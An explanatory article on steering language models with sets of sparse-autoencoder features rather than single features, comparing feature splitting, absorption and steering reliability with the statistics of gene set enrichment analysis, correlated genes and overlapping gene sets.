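# Steering language models with sets of features instead of single features

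## Model features, steering and sets of features

Steering a language model means changing the numbers it computes while it runs, but not its prompt or weights, to change what it writes. Since about 2023, researchers have often steered with features, which are directions inside the model that tend to be active for one recognisable kind of content, such as a city, a mood or a bug in a program. They usually change one feature at a time. This produces good demonstrations but uneven results in systematic tests, and several groups now change a whole set of related features together. Biologists made a similar change about twenty years earlier, when they began testing genes in groups, and they learned in some detail how group tests go wrong.

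### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. Each list is a vector, so we can measure how far it points along a given direction in the space of activations.

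No single number in the list means much on its own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses that would explain why. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction, which usually involves many of the numbers at once. The second, known as superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly. If both are right, the directions are more useful to study than the individual numbers, but researchers first have to find them.

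A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for them. Its first part, the encoder, takes an activation vector h and computes how active each feature in a large dictionary is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction that the encoder checks for feature i, and bᵢ is an offset, typically one that holds the feature at zero until h points far enough that way. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector as a sum:

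ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, the thing the feature adds to the activations when it is active. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following as small as possible:

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with feature activity, which drives most features to zero on any given token. Training does not use a predefined list of concepts.

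Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Features have only numbers after training, and people or programs then name them. The usual method is to collect the texts on which a feature is most active and have a second language model briefly describe what they share. A stricter version then has a language model predict, from the description alone, where the feature will be active in new text. In the 34-million SAE, nearly all the texts that most strongly activated feature 31164353 mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so it was named the Golden Gate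 Bridge feature. At weaker activations it also responded to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes on the study, objects that such names give a false sense of security, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues concede that weak activations are less specific, but answer that the strongest ones have the most effect on behaviour.

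Some labels are wrong even when the feature is strongly active. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the basic experiments on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They found that a feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff" wherever it occurred. A label is best read as a hypothesis based on what the feature responds to, and it does not establish what happens when someone changes the feature.

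### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest way to steer with a feature is to add its decoder direction d to the activations at one layer, with a strength c that the researcher picks:

h′ = h + c·d

A positive c amplifies the feature's content and a negative c suppresses it. Steering shifts the model's activations by the same amount at every token, regardless of how active the feature already was there.

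Clamping instead fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value v. If its current activation is f, the change is

h′ = h + (v − f)·d

so the size of the push depends on the text. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position. They replaced one feature's value in the SAE's reconstruction and left alone the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Ablation is clamping to zero, h′ = h − f·d. It does nothing on tokens where the feature was inactive anyway, which makes it a test of whether the model was using the feature. Adding and clamping to high values test what the direction can do when someone forces it in.

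Steering strengths from different papers are not comparable. Templeton and colleagues measure strength in multiples of the highest activation they had seen for the feature, while Ronge and colleagues report the number by which they multiply the feature's vector.

In the first widely known example, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of the model with this feature turned up online for 24 hours. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives typical answers. The model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross it. Willison reports in a blog note, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden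 Gate".

Templeton and colleagues also found a feature that was active on many kinds of programming error in several languages. When they set it to three times its maximum, Sonnet produced an error message for a program that had no bug. At minus five times its maximum, Sonnet gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. They had chosen the feature's label without using steering, so the match between the label and these effects is evidence that the label is right.

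The researchers selected these examples, and according to the study's appendix, interesting results usually required clamping a feature outside the range it reached on ordinary text. At a hundred times the maximum, the model broke down, often repeating one token forever. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed extreme values because they were changing only one feature, when in normal text several correlated features with related meanings would be active together. They did not test this idea. If it is right, a smaller change to all the correlated features should have the same effect as a large change to one.

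Extending the equation to a feature set is easy:

h′ = h + Σ cⱼdⱼ

Steering with a set of features is hard to compare with steering with one feature, because the set can do better simply by changing the model's activations more. Suppose a researcher adds eleven decoder directions, each of length one and each at strength c. One direction alone would add a vector of length c. If all eleven are perpendicular, the combined vector has length √11·c, or about 3.3c. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5 (0 means perpendicular, 1 means identical), the length is √66·c, or about 8.1c.

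### Splitting and absorption

The suspicion about correlated features fits with feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific features in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the 4-million SAE and eleven in the 34-million SAE. Each of the eleven was more specific, and all pointed in similar directions. What counts as the San Francisco feature therefore depends on dictionary size, and steering with one of the eleven may have only part of the effect of steering with the single feature in the smallest SAE.

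A concept can split cleanly into separate features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word and found one SAE with separate features for capital L and lowercase l. A classifier that used both features did clearly better than one that used either alone. For the letter N, a second feature added almost nothing, so not every concept needs a set.

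Ronge and colleagues found five features about coffee in a single layer of Llama 3.1, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". They wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how all five features responded. The intended feature responded most on only two of the five lists. The five features may well belong together, but their labels are a poor guide to what each one responds to.

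Absorption is another fault, caused by the sparsity penalty. The word "short" begins with S, so an ideal SAE would activate two features for it, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". If their directions are perpendicular and of length one, and each feature has an activation of 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. But the SAE can also add the S direction to the direction of the "short" feature, giving a combined direction of length √2. That single feature then reconstructs the word just as well, with a penalty of about 1.41. Training favours the lower penalty, so the "starts with S" feature ends up inactive on "short".

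Chanin and colleagues first showed this in a toy setting with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When the second occurred only with the first, the SAE's feature for the first switched off whenever the second was present. They found the same pattern in a real SAE for Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. Its "starts with S" feature worked well on most words but was inactive on "short", where a feature for the word itself was active instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped only slightly with the S direction, about a fifth as much as the "starts with S" feature's did, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the S component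 from the feature before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

Absorption appeared in all of the hundreds of SAEs tested. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it, and no choice of size or sparsity eliminated it. The measure probably undercounts absorption, since it counts only cases where one absorbing feature dominates and the main feature is completely inactive.

Splitting and absorption both suggest that one feature may carry only part of a concept. After a split, the rest of the concept is in sibling features with similar directions and, often, similar labels. After absorption, some of it is in features whose labels do not mention the concept. Ablating the "starts with S" feature leaves the "short" feature untouched, and searching the labels for "starts with S" to assemble a set will miss it too. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) report in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated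 Feature Selection* that features useful for steering are often spread over groups of similar neighbours, some of which score poorly when judged alone.

### Reliability and interpretability

People who favour feature sets tend to make two claims at once, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Reliability is how consistently an intervention has the intended effect across prompts and settings, without damaging other output. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews tests in which steering worked on average but had no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts. The vectors in those tests came from contrasting example answers, not from an SAE, but they enter the model through the same equation. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, increased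 the steering strength in steps, recorded how far the model's preference moved towards the target answer, and took the slope of the best-fitting straight line. The slope varied a great deal across six models and 38 datasets. It tended to be steeper where the activations for the two kinds of answer lay further apart relative to their scatter (a correlation of 0.76). Their tests were all multiple-choice, and they did not check whether the steered models still wrote fluently, so the slope does not measure damage to other output.

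Steering with SAE features can also be sensitive to the strength setting. Ronge and colleagues steered Llama with a tennis feature on a prompt about the writer's favourite sport. The answer changed from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee and health produced text about coffee at strength 5 and tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar was breaking down. These single prompts don't give a failure rate, but one can be measured with benchmarks such as AxBench, which compares steering methods over many concepts.

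An intervention is interpretable if its description is correct about both what the features respond to and what changing them will do. Templeton and colleagues checked these separately, as specificity and influence on behaviour. In two worked examples, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much ablating it changed the answer was only about 0.12. A feature can also give quite precise control under a wrong label, as the "coff" feature shows. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". Sets could widen this gap between control and understanding, because three hundred features might steer a model more dependably than one even if nobody could say what they have in common.

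Geneticists face a similar problem. An expression experiment measures the activity of some 20,000 human genes at once, and many of the changes are too small to trust individually. Database records about each gene are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Curators group genes by reading the literature, and algorithms group genes whose activity rises and falls together. Gene set enrichment analysis, the best-known method for testing such groups, checks for small shifts that many members share. An SAE dictionary also has many small measured units, doubtful labels and groupings from different sources, so the same statistical mistakes are possible. The parallel is weaker in one respect, because a gene is the same in every laboratory, while San Francisco may be one, two or eleven features depending on the SAE.

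Steering with a feature set should change the model's behaviour more consistently than steering with the best single feature, when both disturb the model equally. It should also change that behaviour more than steering with an equally large set chosen without regard to the behaviour. If the set passes both tests, we can then ask whether someone could have predicted the change from the set's name.

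## The diabetes study behind gene set enrichment analysis

Type 2 diabetes develops partly because muscle and other tissues stop responding properly to insulin. In 2003 Mootha and colleagues looked for the genes involved by comparing thigh muscle from Swedish men with and without the disease. They measured gene expression, the amount of RNA each gene was producing, for over 22,000 genes. They had usable results from 43 men of similar age: 17 with normal glucose tolerance, 18 with newly diagnosed and untreated diabetes, and 8 with impaired glucose tolerance, which often comes before diabetes.

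No single gene differed significantly between the groups. About 11,000 genes were active enough to analyse, and about 550 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers had to correct for the number of tests. The study had too few men for small differences to remain significant after the correction.

They then tested 149 sets of genes, which they had chosen without looking at the results. The highest-scoring set was 106 genes involved in oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells use oxygen to release energy from food. Expression of a typical gene in this set was only about 20% lower in the diabetic men, but 94 of the 106 genes had lower expression. The researchers shuffled the men's diagnoses at random 1,000 times, and the best of the 149 sets scored higher than the real top score in only 29 of the shuffles. That gives a p-value of 0.029, which is the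 chance of a result at least this strong if diagnosis made no difference.

A short calculation explains why pooling helps. Suppose there are n people in each group, and a gene's average expression is α above some baseline in one group and α below it in the other, with random variation σ between people. The signal-to-noise ratio for that gene is proportional to

√n · α/σ

For the sum of M such genes it is proportional to

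√(nM) · α/σ

so pooling M genes helps as much as testing M times as many people. For 106 genes the ratio would be about ten times higher. This assumes that the noise in each gene is independent of the noise in the others. In practice related genes share much of their noise, and the gain is smaller.

About two-thirds of the genes in the set rose and fell together across mouse tissues, and these accounted for most of the signal. Tested separately, they had a p-value of 0.001, against 0.226 for the rest. Mootha and colleagues treat these p-values as nominal because they picked out the subset after seeing the first result. They got better evidence by making mouse muscle cells produce more PGC-1α, a protein that helps to switch on mitochondrial genes. Almost exactly the same subset became more active, so the textbook pathway contained a group of genes under common control as well as many others.

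In the same study, the average expression of the coregulated subset explained 22% of the variation in the men's aerobic capacity, but the subset's top-ranking gene, UQCRB, explained 31% on its own. Choosing a gene because it ranks highest tends to overstate its effect, so UQCRB's advantage might shrink in new data. Still, even when a set is the best way to find an effect, a single gene may measure it better.

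Later muscle studies did not all agree. *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) cites expression studies and work on living people to support the finding. But *Gene Expression in Skeletal Muscle Biopsies from People with Type 2 Diabetes* reports no significant change in the oxidative phosphorylation genes as a group, either in diabetic men or in close relatives of people with diabetes, although several individual genes for mitochondrial function had lower expression. That study used arrays covering about twice as many transcripts, which may explain some of the difference.

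### Where gene sets come from

Mootha and colleagues used 149 gene sets. They compiled 113 from what was known about metabolism, partly by reading textbooks and reviews themselves and partly by downloading existing lists. An algorithm produced the other 36 by clustering genes whose expression rose and fell together across 46 mouse tissues. For language model features, the nearest equivalent of the first kind is a set that people assemble from feature labels, and the nearest equivalent of the second is a co-activation module, which is a set of features that tend to be active together.

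Most researchers now take their sets from a pathway database, where curators have recorded which genes take part in each process. Gene Ontology arranges its terms in a hierarchy, so a gene listed under a narrow term also belongs to the broader terms above it. KEGG and Reactome organise genes by pathway, such as the chain of reactions that breaks down glucose.

Subramanian and colleagues combined several such sources in a collection called MSigDB. Its first version had 1,325 sets:

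- 522 were functional sets, mostly pathways from curated databases, with 50 sets of genes that had responded together to some drug or genetic change.
- 427 were "neighbourhoods" of genes whose expression closely followed that of a known cancer gene. According to the *Supporting Text* to the paper, a gene needed a correlation of at least 0.85 to get in.
- 319 were sets of genes that lie on the same chromosome or the same part of one.
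- 57 were sets of genes with the same short regulatory sequence nearby.

The collection has grown a great deal. Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2021), in *Silver*, took 5,917 Gene Ontology sets from one later release. Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) note in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* that Reactome keeps growing as curators work through the literature, while the copy of KEGG in MSigDB has not changed since 2010. A test can only find sets that are in the database, and for some conditions the known genes are barely represented.

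### The over-representation test

The simplest way to test a set is to choose a cut-off, list the genes that pass it, and ask whether the set has more genes on the list than chance would put there. Suppose an experiment measures 20 genes and 5 of them pass. A pathway has 4 genes, and 3 of these are among the 5. On average we would expect only one. If we drew 5 of the 20 genes at random, the probability of getting exactly k from the pathway would be

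P(k) = C(4, k) · C(16, 5 − k) / C(20, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. Three pathway genes have a probability of 480/15,504 and four have 16/15,504, so the chance of three or more is about 0.032.

The p-value depends heavily on the cut-off. If we relax the cut-off so that the number of genes passing rises from 5 to 8, and none of the extra 3 is in the pathway, the p-value rises to 0.15. A gene that just misses the cut-off also counts the same as one that shows no change. The test was a poor fit for the diabetes data because no gene had passed a proper significance threshold and the real differences were small. Subramanian and colleagues found that the test missed the oxidative phosphorylation set, with a p-value of 0.08.

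The background, the set of genes from which the random draw is made, also matters. It should include only genes that could have made the list. Bora and colleagues ran the test on one dataset with the detected genes as background and found 207 significant pathways. When they used all annotated genes instead, they got 601 more, which they count as false positives. Undetected genes cannot make the list, so including them makes every pathway of active genes look over-represented. Including a sparse autoencoder's dead features in the background would have the same effect.

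The over-representation test is still very common despite these problems, because it is quick and needs only a list of genes. Bora and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 articles a year use enrichment analysis of some kind.

### Gene set enrichment analysis by hand

Gene set enrichment analysis ranks every gene, without a cut-off, by how strongly its expression differs between the groups, from highest in one group to highest in the other. It then goes down the ranking, adding to a running sum at each gene in the set and subtracting from it at each gene outside the set. If the set's genes are concentrated near the top, the sum rises early to a high peak. The height of that peak is the enrichment score.

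In the 2003 version, if G of the N genes are in the set, each gene in the set adds √((N − G)/G) to the running sum and each other gene subtracts √(G/(N − G)), so the sum returns to zero at the end of the list. With ten genes and a set of five, the steps are +1 and −1.

| Rank | Difference between groups | In the set? | Running sum, 2003 | Step, 2005 | Running sum, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
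| 1 | 0.8 | yes | 1 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | yes | 2 | +0.30 | **0.70** |
| 3 | 0.5 | no | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.3 | yes | 2 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.2 | no | 1 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| 6 | −0.1 | yes | 2 | +0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 | −0.2 | yes | **3** | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| 8 | −0.4 | no | 2 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 9 | −0.5 | no | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −0.7 | no | 0 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

The 2003 score for this set is 3. To see whether that is unusual, we shuffle the diagnoses among the people, rank all the genes again and recalculate the score, typically 1,000 times. Each person's measurements stay together, so shuffling breaks the genes' connection with the diagnosis but preserves how they vary with each other.

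Mootha and colleagues tested 149 gene sets, so they recorded the highest score that any set achieved in each shuffle and compared the highest score from the real data with those. This controls the probability of even one false positive. Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gene Set Analysis* that, strictly, a significant maximum shows only that at least one set is associated with the diagnosis.

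### What changed in 2005

In the table, the 2003 score peaks at rank 7 because of two genes that differ only slightly between the groups, and in the wrong direction. With equal steps, a set can score well just because its members are bunched together, even in the middle of the ranking. Subramanian and colleagues found this in real data when they compared cells from men and women. A set of genes related to immune cell receptors was bunched in the middle and had a p-value of 0.023, although it had no evident connection with sex.

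Their revision makes each upward step proportional to the size of the gene's difference, |r|. After i genes the running sum is

(sum of |r| over members so far) / (sum of |r| over all members) − (non-members so far) / (N − G)

and the enrichment score is its largest distance from zero in either direction. In the example, the members' differences add up to 2.0 in size, so the top gene contributes 0.8/2.0 = 0.40. The score is now 0.70 and the peak comes at rank 2. Genes 6 and 7 add only 0.15 between them. In the comparison of men and women, the p-value of the immune set rose to 0.54, while that of a set expected to be higher in women, genes that escape X-chromosome inactivation, fell from 0.007 to below 0.001.

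Weighting also helps detect sets in which only some members respond. The *Supporting Text* describes 40 genes that the tumour-suppressor protein p53 is known to activate. In cancer cell lines they split into two groups with some scatter. Many of the genes were near the top of the ranking, but the set was significant only with weighted steps, not with equal ones. The members up to the peak (or, for a negative score, from the lowest point on) are called the leading edge, here the genes at ranks 1 and 2. These members account for the result and are often a minority of the set.

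The 2003 formula could also favor a larger set over a better-placed smaller one. Maleki and colleagues use an invented example to describe this objection, which Damian and Gorfine raised in 2004. One set has n genes, all at the very top of the ranking. A second set has the next 5n genes, and a third has the remaining 4n. The 2003 formula gives the first set a score of 3n and the second 4n, even though the first could not be placed any better. The 2005 formula gives them 1.0 and 0.8, which is the right order.

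Sets of different sizes still produce different scores by chance, so Subramanian and colleagues also normalize the scores. They divide each score by the same set's average score in the shuffled data, averaging positive and negative scores separately. If our set's positive scores in the shuffled data averaged 0.35, its normalized score would be 0.70/0.35 = 2.0. Maleki and colleagues are not convinced that this fully removes the effect of size.

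The last major change was to the correction for testing many sets. The original method guarded against even one false positive, which was so strict that it found no significant sets when comparing men and women. The revised method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results, and it found the Y chromosome, as expected. To estimate this rate for a normalized score of 2.0, we divide the fraction of positive scores from shuffled data that reach 2.0 by the same fraction for the real data. If those fractions are 1% and 5%, the rate is 0.01/0.05, or 20%.

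Subramanian and colleagues report gene sets with a false discovery rate of up to 25%, so as many as a quarter of their findings may be false. They justify this limit by saying that the purpose is to generate hypotheses. The oxidative phosphorylation set has a rate of 4% in the revised analysis, compared with 50% in the over-representation test.

They also checked whether sets give more repeatable results than single genes, using two lung cancer studies, a Boston study of 62 patients and a Michigan study of 86. Only 12 genes were among the 100 most strongly linked to poor outcome in both studies. Enrichment analysis found 8 significant sets in the Boston data and 11 in the Michigan data, with 4 in common. Two of these 4 concern the same process, the attachment of amino acids to transfer RNA, so they are not really separate agreements. A third study, of 24 tumours, had no significant sets.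 The overlap between the two larger studies is still far more than chance would produce with hundreds of sets to choose from, and it is the paper's most direct evidence that sets are more reliable.

### What the p-value means

By 2007 biologists had dozens of gene set tests, which often disagreed. In *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, Goeman and Bühlmann (2007) traced much of the disagreement to differences in what the tests compared a set with and what they treated as the random sample.

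A competitive test compares the genes in the set with the genes outside it. Its null hypothesis, the claim a significant result is evidence against, is that genes in the set are affected no more often than the others. A self-contained test looks only at the set, and its null hypothesis is that no gene in the set is affected. In steering, comparing a model steered with a feature set to the unsteered model is a self-contained test, while comparing the set with other features is a competitive test.

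Suppose 30% of a set's genes respond to a drug, and so do 30% of all other genes. A good self-contained test would find the set significant because some of its genes respond, but a competitive test should not, because its genes are no more likely to respond than the others. Self-contained tests are therefore more powerful but can be too easy to pass. For example, in a comparison of cancerous and healthy tissue, almost every set is likely to contain some affected gene. *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* found that two self-contained methods frequently classified every set as significant, whereas several competitive methods, including gene set enrichment analysis, frequently classified none as significant.

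In a competitive test, a set's result can get worse because genes outside the set responded more strongly, even if nothing about the set has changed. A set containing only one gene can fail the test even when that gene is clearly affected. Goeman and Bühlmann prefer self-contained tests, partly because a self-contained test of a single gene gives the same result as an ordinary test of that gene.

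The other choice is whether to shuffle people's diagnoses or the genes. If we shuffle diagnoses, a small p-value is evidence that the result would hold if we repeated the experiment with new people. If we shuffle genes, by comparing the set with random sets of the same size, a small p-value is evidence that the result would hold for new genes measured in the same people. The over-representation test has the same interpretation as gene shuffling because it also treats the genes as random draws.

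In the ten-gene example, there are 252 ways to choose five genes, and 45 of them have a 2003 score of 3 or more, so gene shuffling gives a p-value of 45/252, or 0.18. This calculation uses only the ranking of the genes, so the p-value would be the same whether the ranking came from two people or two hundred. Goeman and Bühlmann mention a method whose developers said it could give statistically meaningful results without repeating the experiment on anyone else. That is true only if a repeat means measuring new genes in the same people. Biologists repeat experiments with new people, and they will usually assume the p-value applies to them.

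Gene shuffling also treats the genes as independent. If they were, a fall in 94 of 106 genes would be like getting 94 heads in 106 coin tosses, which has a probability of less than one in a trillion. Mootha and colleagues' p-value of 0.029 is more believable because shuffling diagnoses preserves the correlations between genes.

Gene set enrichment analysis mixes the two approaches. Its score is competitive, since genes outside the set lower the running sum. But shuffling the diagnoses breaks their connection with every gene, inside the set and outside it, so the p-value tests whether any gene is associated with the diagnosis. Goeman and Bühlmann argue that this mismatch makes the result hard to interpret. They also suspect that it reduces the method's power, which might be why its user guide recommended a false discovery rate as high as 25%.

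They recommend a self-contained test that shuffles people's diagnoses, but many experiments are too small for that. With three patients and three controls, there are only 20 ways to assign the diagnoses, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05, and no set would remain significant after correction for hundreds of tests. For small samples, the enrichment software offers the option of shuffling genes instead. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly accurate and may produce false positives, because it ignores the correlations between genes.

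## How correlated genes, overlapping sets and arbitrary boundaries mislead the tests

The expression levels of genes in a pathway tend to rise and fall together, so a chance fluctuation that affects one gene usually affects many. A test that counts each gene as separate evidence will overstate the evidence for an effect on the set. Gene sets also overlap, and which genes a set includes depends on who defined it and when. Biologists have measured the errors each of these problems causes and proposed corrections, most of which make real effects harder to detect.

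### Correlated genes

Suppose a set has m genes. Each gene has a score, such as a t-statistic for the difference between patients and controls, with variance σ², and the average correlation between the scores of two genes is ρ. The variance of the sum of the scores has m variance terms, one for each gene, and m(m − 1) covariance terms, two for each pair. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

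[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent genes this would be σ²/m. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the variance inflation factor. With 100 genes and an average correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the standard error is about 2.4 (√5.95) times the one a test assuming independence would use.

A correlation of 0.05 is hard to see in any one pair of genes, but a set of 100 genes has 4,950 pairs, so the effect adds up. However many genes we add, the variance of the average stays above ρσ². At this correlation, no set can therefore reduce noise more than 20 independent genes would, and a set of 100 reduces it about as much as 17 would. In the diabetes study, pooling 106 genes would have improved the signal-to-noise ratio about tenfold if they were independent, but only about fourfold with a correlation of 0.05.

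False positives become much more common. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from its expected value. If the true standard error is 2.44 times the assumed one, that threshold is 0.80 true standard errors from the expected value, and the average crosses it by chance 42% of the time.

Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, found nearly this rate in a simulation. They generated data on 10,000 genes for two groups of four samples, with no real difference between the groups. The 100 genes in the tested set had a correlation of 0.05 with each other, and the rest were uncorrelated. Four existing competitive tests gave false positives in 37% to 42% of cases at the 5% level and in 24% to 28% at the 1% level. All four calculated p-values by shuffling genes or by a formula that approximates shuffling. A random set of 100 genes has almost no internal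 correlation, so its average varies much less than that of the tested set, which makes the tested set look unusual.

Real data have the same problem. In *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010) collected 202 public human and mouse datasets with 8,656 arrays (an array measures the gene expression of one sample). Correlation was generally higher within gene sets than among random genes. Sets with high correlation on one type of array usually had high correlation on another, even though the experiments were different.

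They then shuffled the sample labels in each dataset 10,000 times and ran a standard over-representation test on each shuffle. Because the labels were random, any significant set was a false positive. They corrected for testing many sets, so at most 5% of the shuffles should have produced any significant set, but the share was often above 50% and sometimes above 80%.

The sets that the tests often flagged with shuffled labels also tended to be flagged with the real ones, so the same false result can appear in study after study and look like a replication. Correlation within a set is present whatever the experiment, so Gatti and colleagues reject the view of some biologists that it is a sign that a finding is plausible.

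Narise, Sakurai and colleagues (2017), in *Co-expressed Pathways DataBase for Tomato*, ran into this problem when predicting what tomato genes do. For each of 13,183 genes, they ranked all the others by how closely their expression followed that gene's, and tested which pathways were concentrated near the top. Pathways whose genes were highly correlated with each other tended to get small p-values even for genes outside the pathway, and photosynthesis was often near the top of the results. Some of these results may be real, since photosynthesis genes may be related to many others, but they hide the other pathways. Narise, Sakurai and colleagues therefore compared each pathway's score for one gene with its scores for all the other genes, so that photosynthesis ranks highly for a gene only when its score is higher than it usually is.

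Gatti and colleagues recommend shuffling samples instead of genes, which preserves the correlations between genes. In their data, this brought the false positive rate down to the intended level, but *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* reports that it performs poorly with about seven or fewer samples per group.

Wu and Smyth's method, CAMERA, instead estimates the correlation and corrects for it. It removes the average difference between the experimental groups and measures how the remaining variation in the set's genes is correlated across samples. It needs only one average correlation for each set, so it can work with few samples. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the resulting statistic as

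t = δ / ( s · √( VIF/m + 1/(G − m) ) )

where δ is the average score inside the set minus the average outside, s is the standard deviation of the scores, G is the total number of genes and VIF is the variance inflation factor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 genes are in the set and their average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. If we ignore correlation, t is 3.0 and the p-value is about 0.003. With an inflation factor of 5.95, t is 1.2 and the p-value is about 0.22.

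In Wu and Smyth's simulation, CAMERA's false positive rate was 4.8% at the 5% level, but it misses more real effects. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* describes seven datasets in which a test that assumed independence found both a true set and a false one. CAMERA eliminated the false set in all seven but missed the true set in two. CAMERA also assumes that all genes in a set are equally variable, which *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* found false for most sets.

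Wu and Smyth's software originally estimated a correlation for each set, but it now uses a fixed value of 0.01 for every set by default. RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)* describes this as a compromise, because estimating the correlation controls errors rigorously but highly coregulated sets that make biological sense may not reach the top of the list. If the true correlation in a set of 100 genes is 0.05, the software allows for an inflation factor of 1.99 instead of 5.95, and by the same calculation as before, about 26% of tests at the 5% level would be false positives. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain*, from 2026, reports a more cautious approach, using fixed correlations of 0.01 and 0.05 as well as estimated ones in its main analyses. If a set is significant only when the correlation is fixed at 0.01, its significance may be due to that assumption.

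### Overlapping sets

When gene sets overlap, a real effect in one can make others look significant. Suppose an experiment measures 10,000 genes and 500 pass the cut-off, so we expect 2 to pass in any set of 40. Sets A and B each have 40 genes, of which 20 pass in A and 11 in B. The probability of B's result happening by chance is about three in a million. But the two sets share 15 genes, which include 10 of the 11 that pass in B. Only 1 of B's other 25 genes passes, about as many as we would expect by chance, while 10 of A's other 25 do. There is therefore evidence for A but none for B beyond what it shares with A, although testing each set separately would report both as significant.

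Simillion, Liechti and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank*, measured how often gene sets overlap. In the table, the overlap of a pair is the number of genes in both sets as a percentage of the number in at least one.

| Database | Sets | Pairs with a gene in common | Median overlap of those pairs | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEGG | 956 | 13.1% | 4.1% | 100% |
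| Reactome | 1,784 | 11.8% | 2.4% | 100% |
| WikiPathways | 239 | 26.5% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Pathway Interaction Database | 186 | 50.5% | 3.5% | 64% |

Most overlaps are small, but KEGG alone has almost 60,000 overlapping pairs of sets. Three of the four databases have at least one pair of sets with exactly the same genes.

In *A Bayesian variable selection procedure to rank overlapping gene sets*, Skarman, Shariati and colleagues (2012) compared gene expression in udder samples from 16 cows 24 hours and 192 hours after *E. coli* infection. The focal adhesion pathway, which has 152 genes, was highly significant when tested alone, but it shares 50 of those genes with the 63-gene ECM-receptor interaction pathway. The researchers then fitted all 196 pathways in one model, so that each had to explain something the others did not. The ECM-receptor pathway still ranked highly, but the probability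 that focal adhesion belonged in the model was only 0.013.

A joint model cannot always separate two overlapping sets. KEGG's pathways for Huntington's and Parkinson's disease share 81% of the genes in the smaller pathway. Both ranked highly when each was tested alone, but neither stood out in the joint model, where one could largely substitute for the other.

SetRank, proposed by Simillion and colleagues, compares pairs of significant gene sets that overlap substantially. It removes the genes the two sets share and tests what is left of each. If only one is still significant, SetRank discards the other set. If neither is, the effect lies in the shared genes, and SetRank keeps both sets and marks the pair.

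The alternative is to keep every set whole but give less weight to genes in several sets. *Down-weighting overlapping genes improves gene set analysis* (Tarca, Draghici and colleagues, 2012) does this with a method called PADOG, which averages the absolute values of the genes' t-statistics, with a weight of 2 for genes in only one set, falling to 1 for genes in the most sets. Given two sets of 50 genes, each with 20 that changed, PADOG ranks a set higher if its changed genes are in no other set. About 42% of the genes in the paper's 143 KEGG pathways were in more than one pathway.

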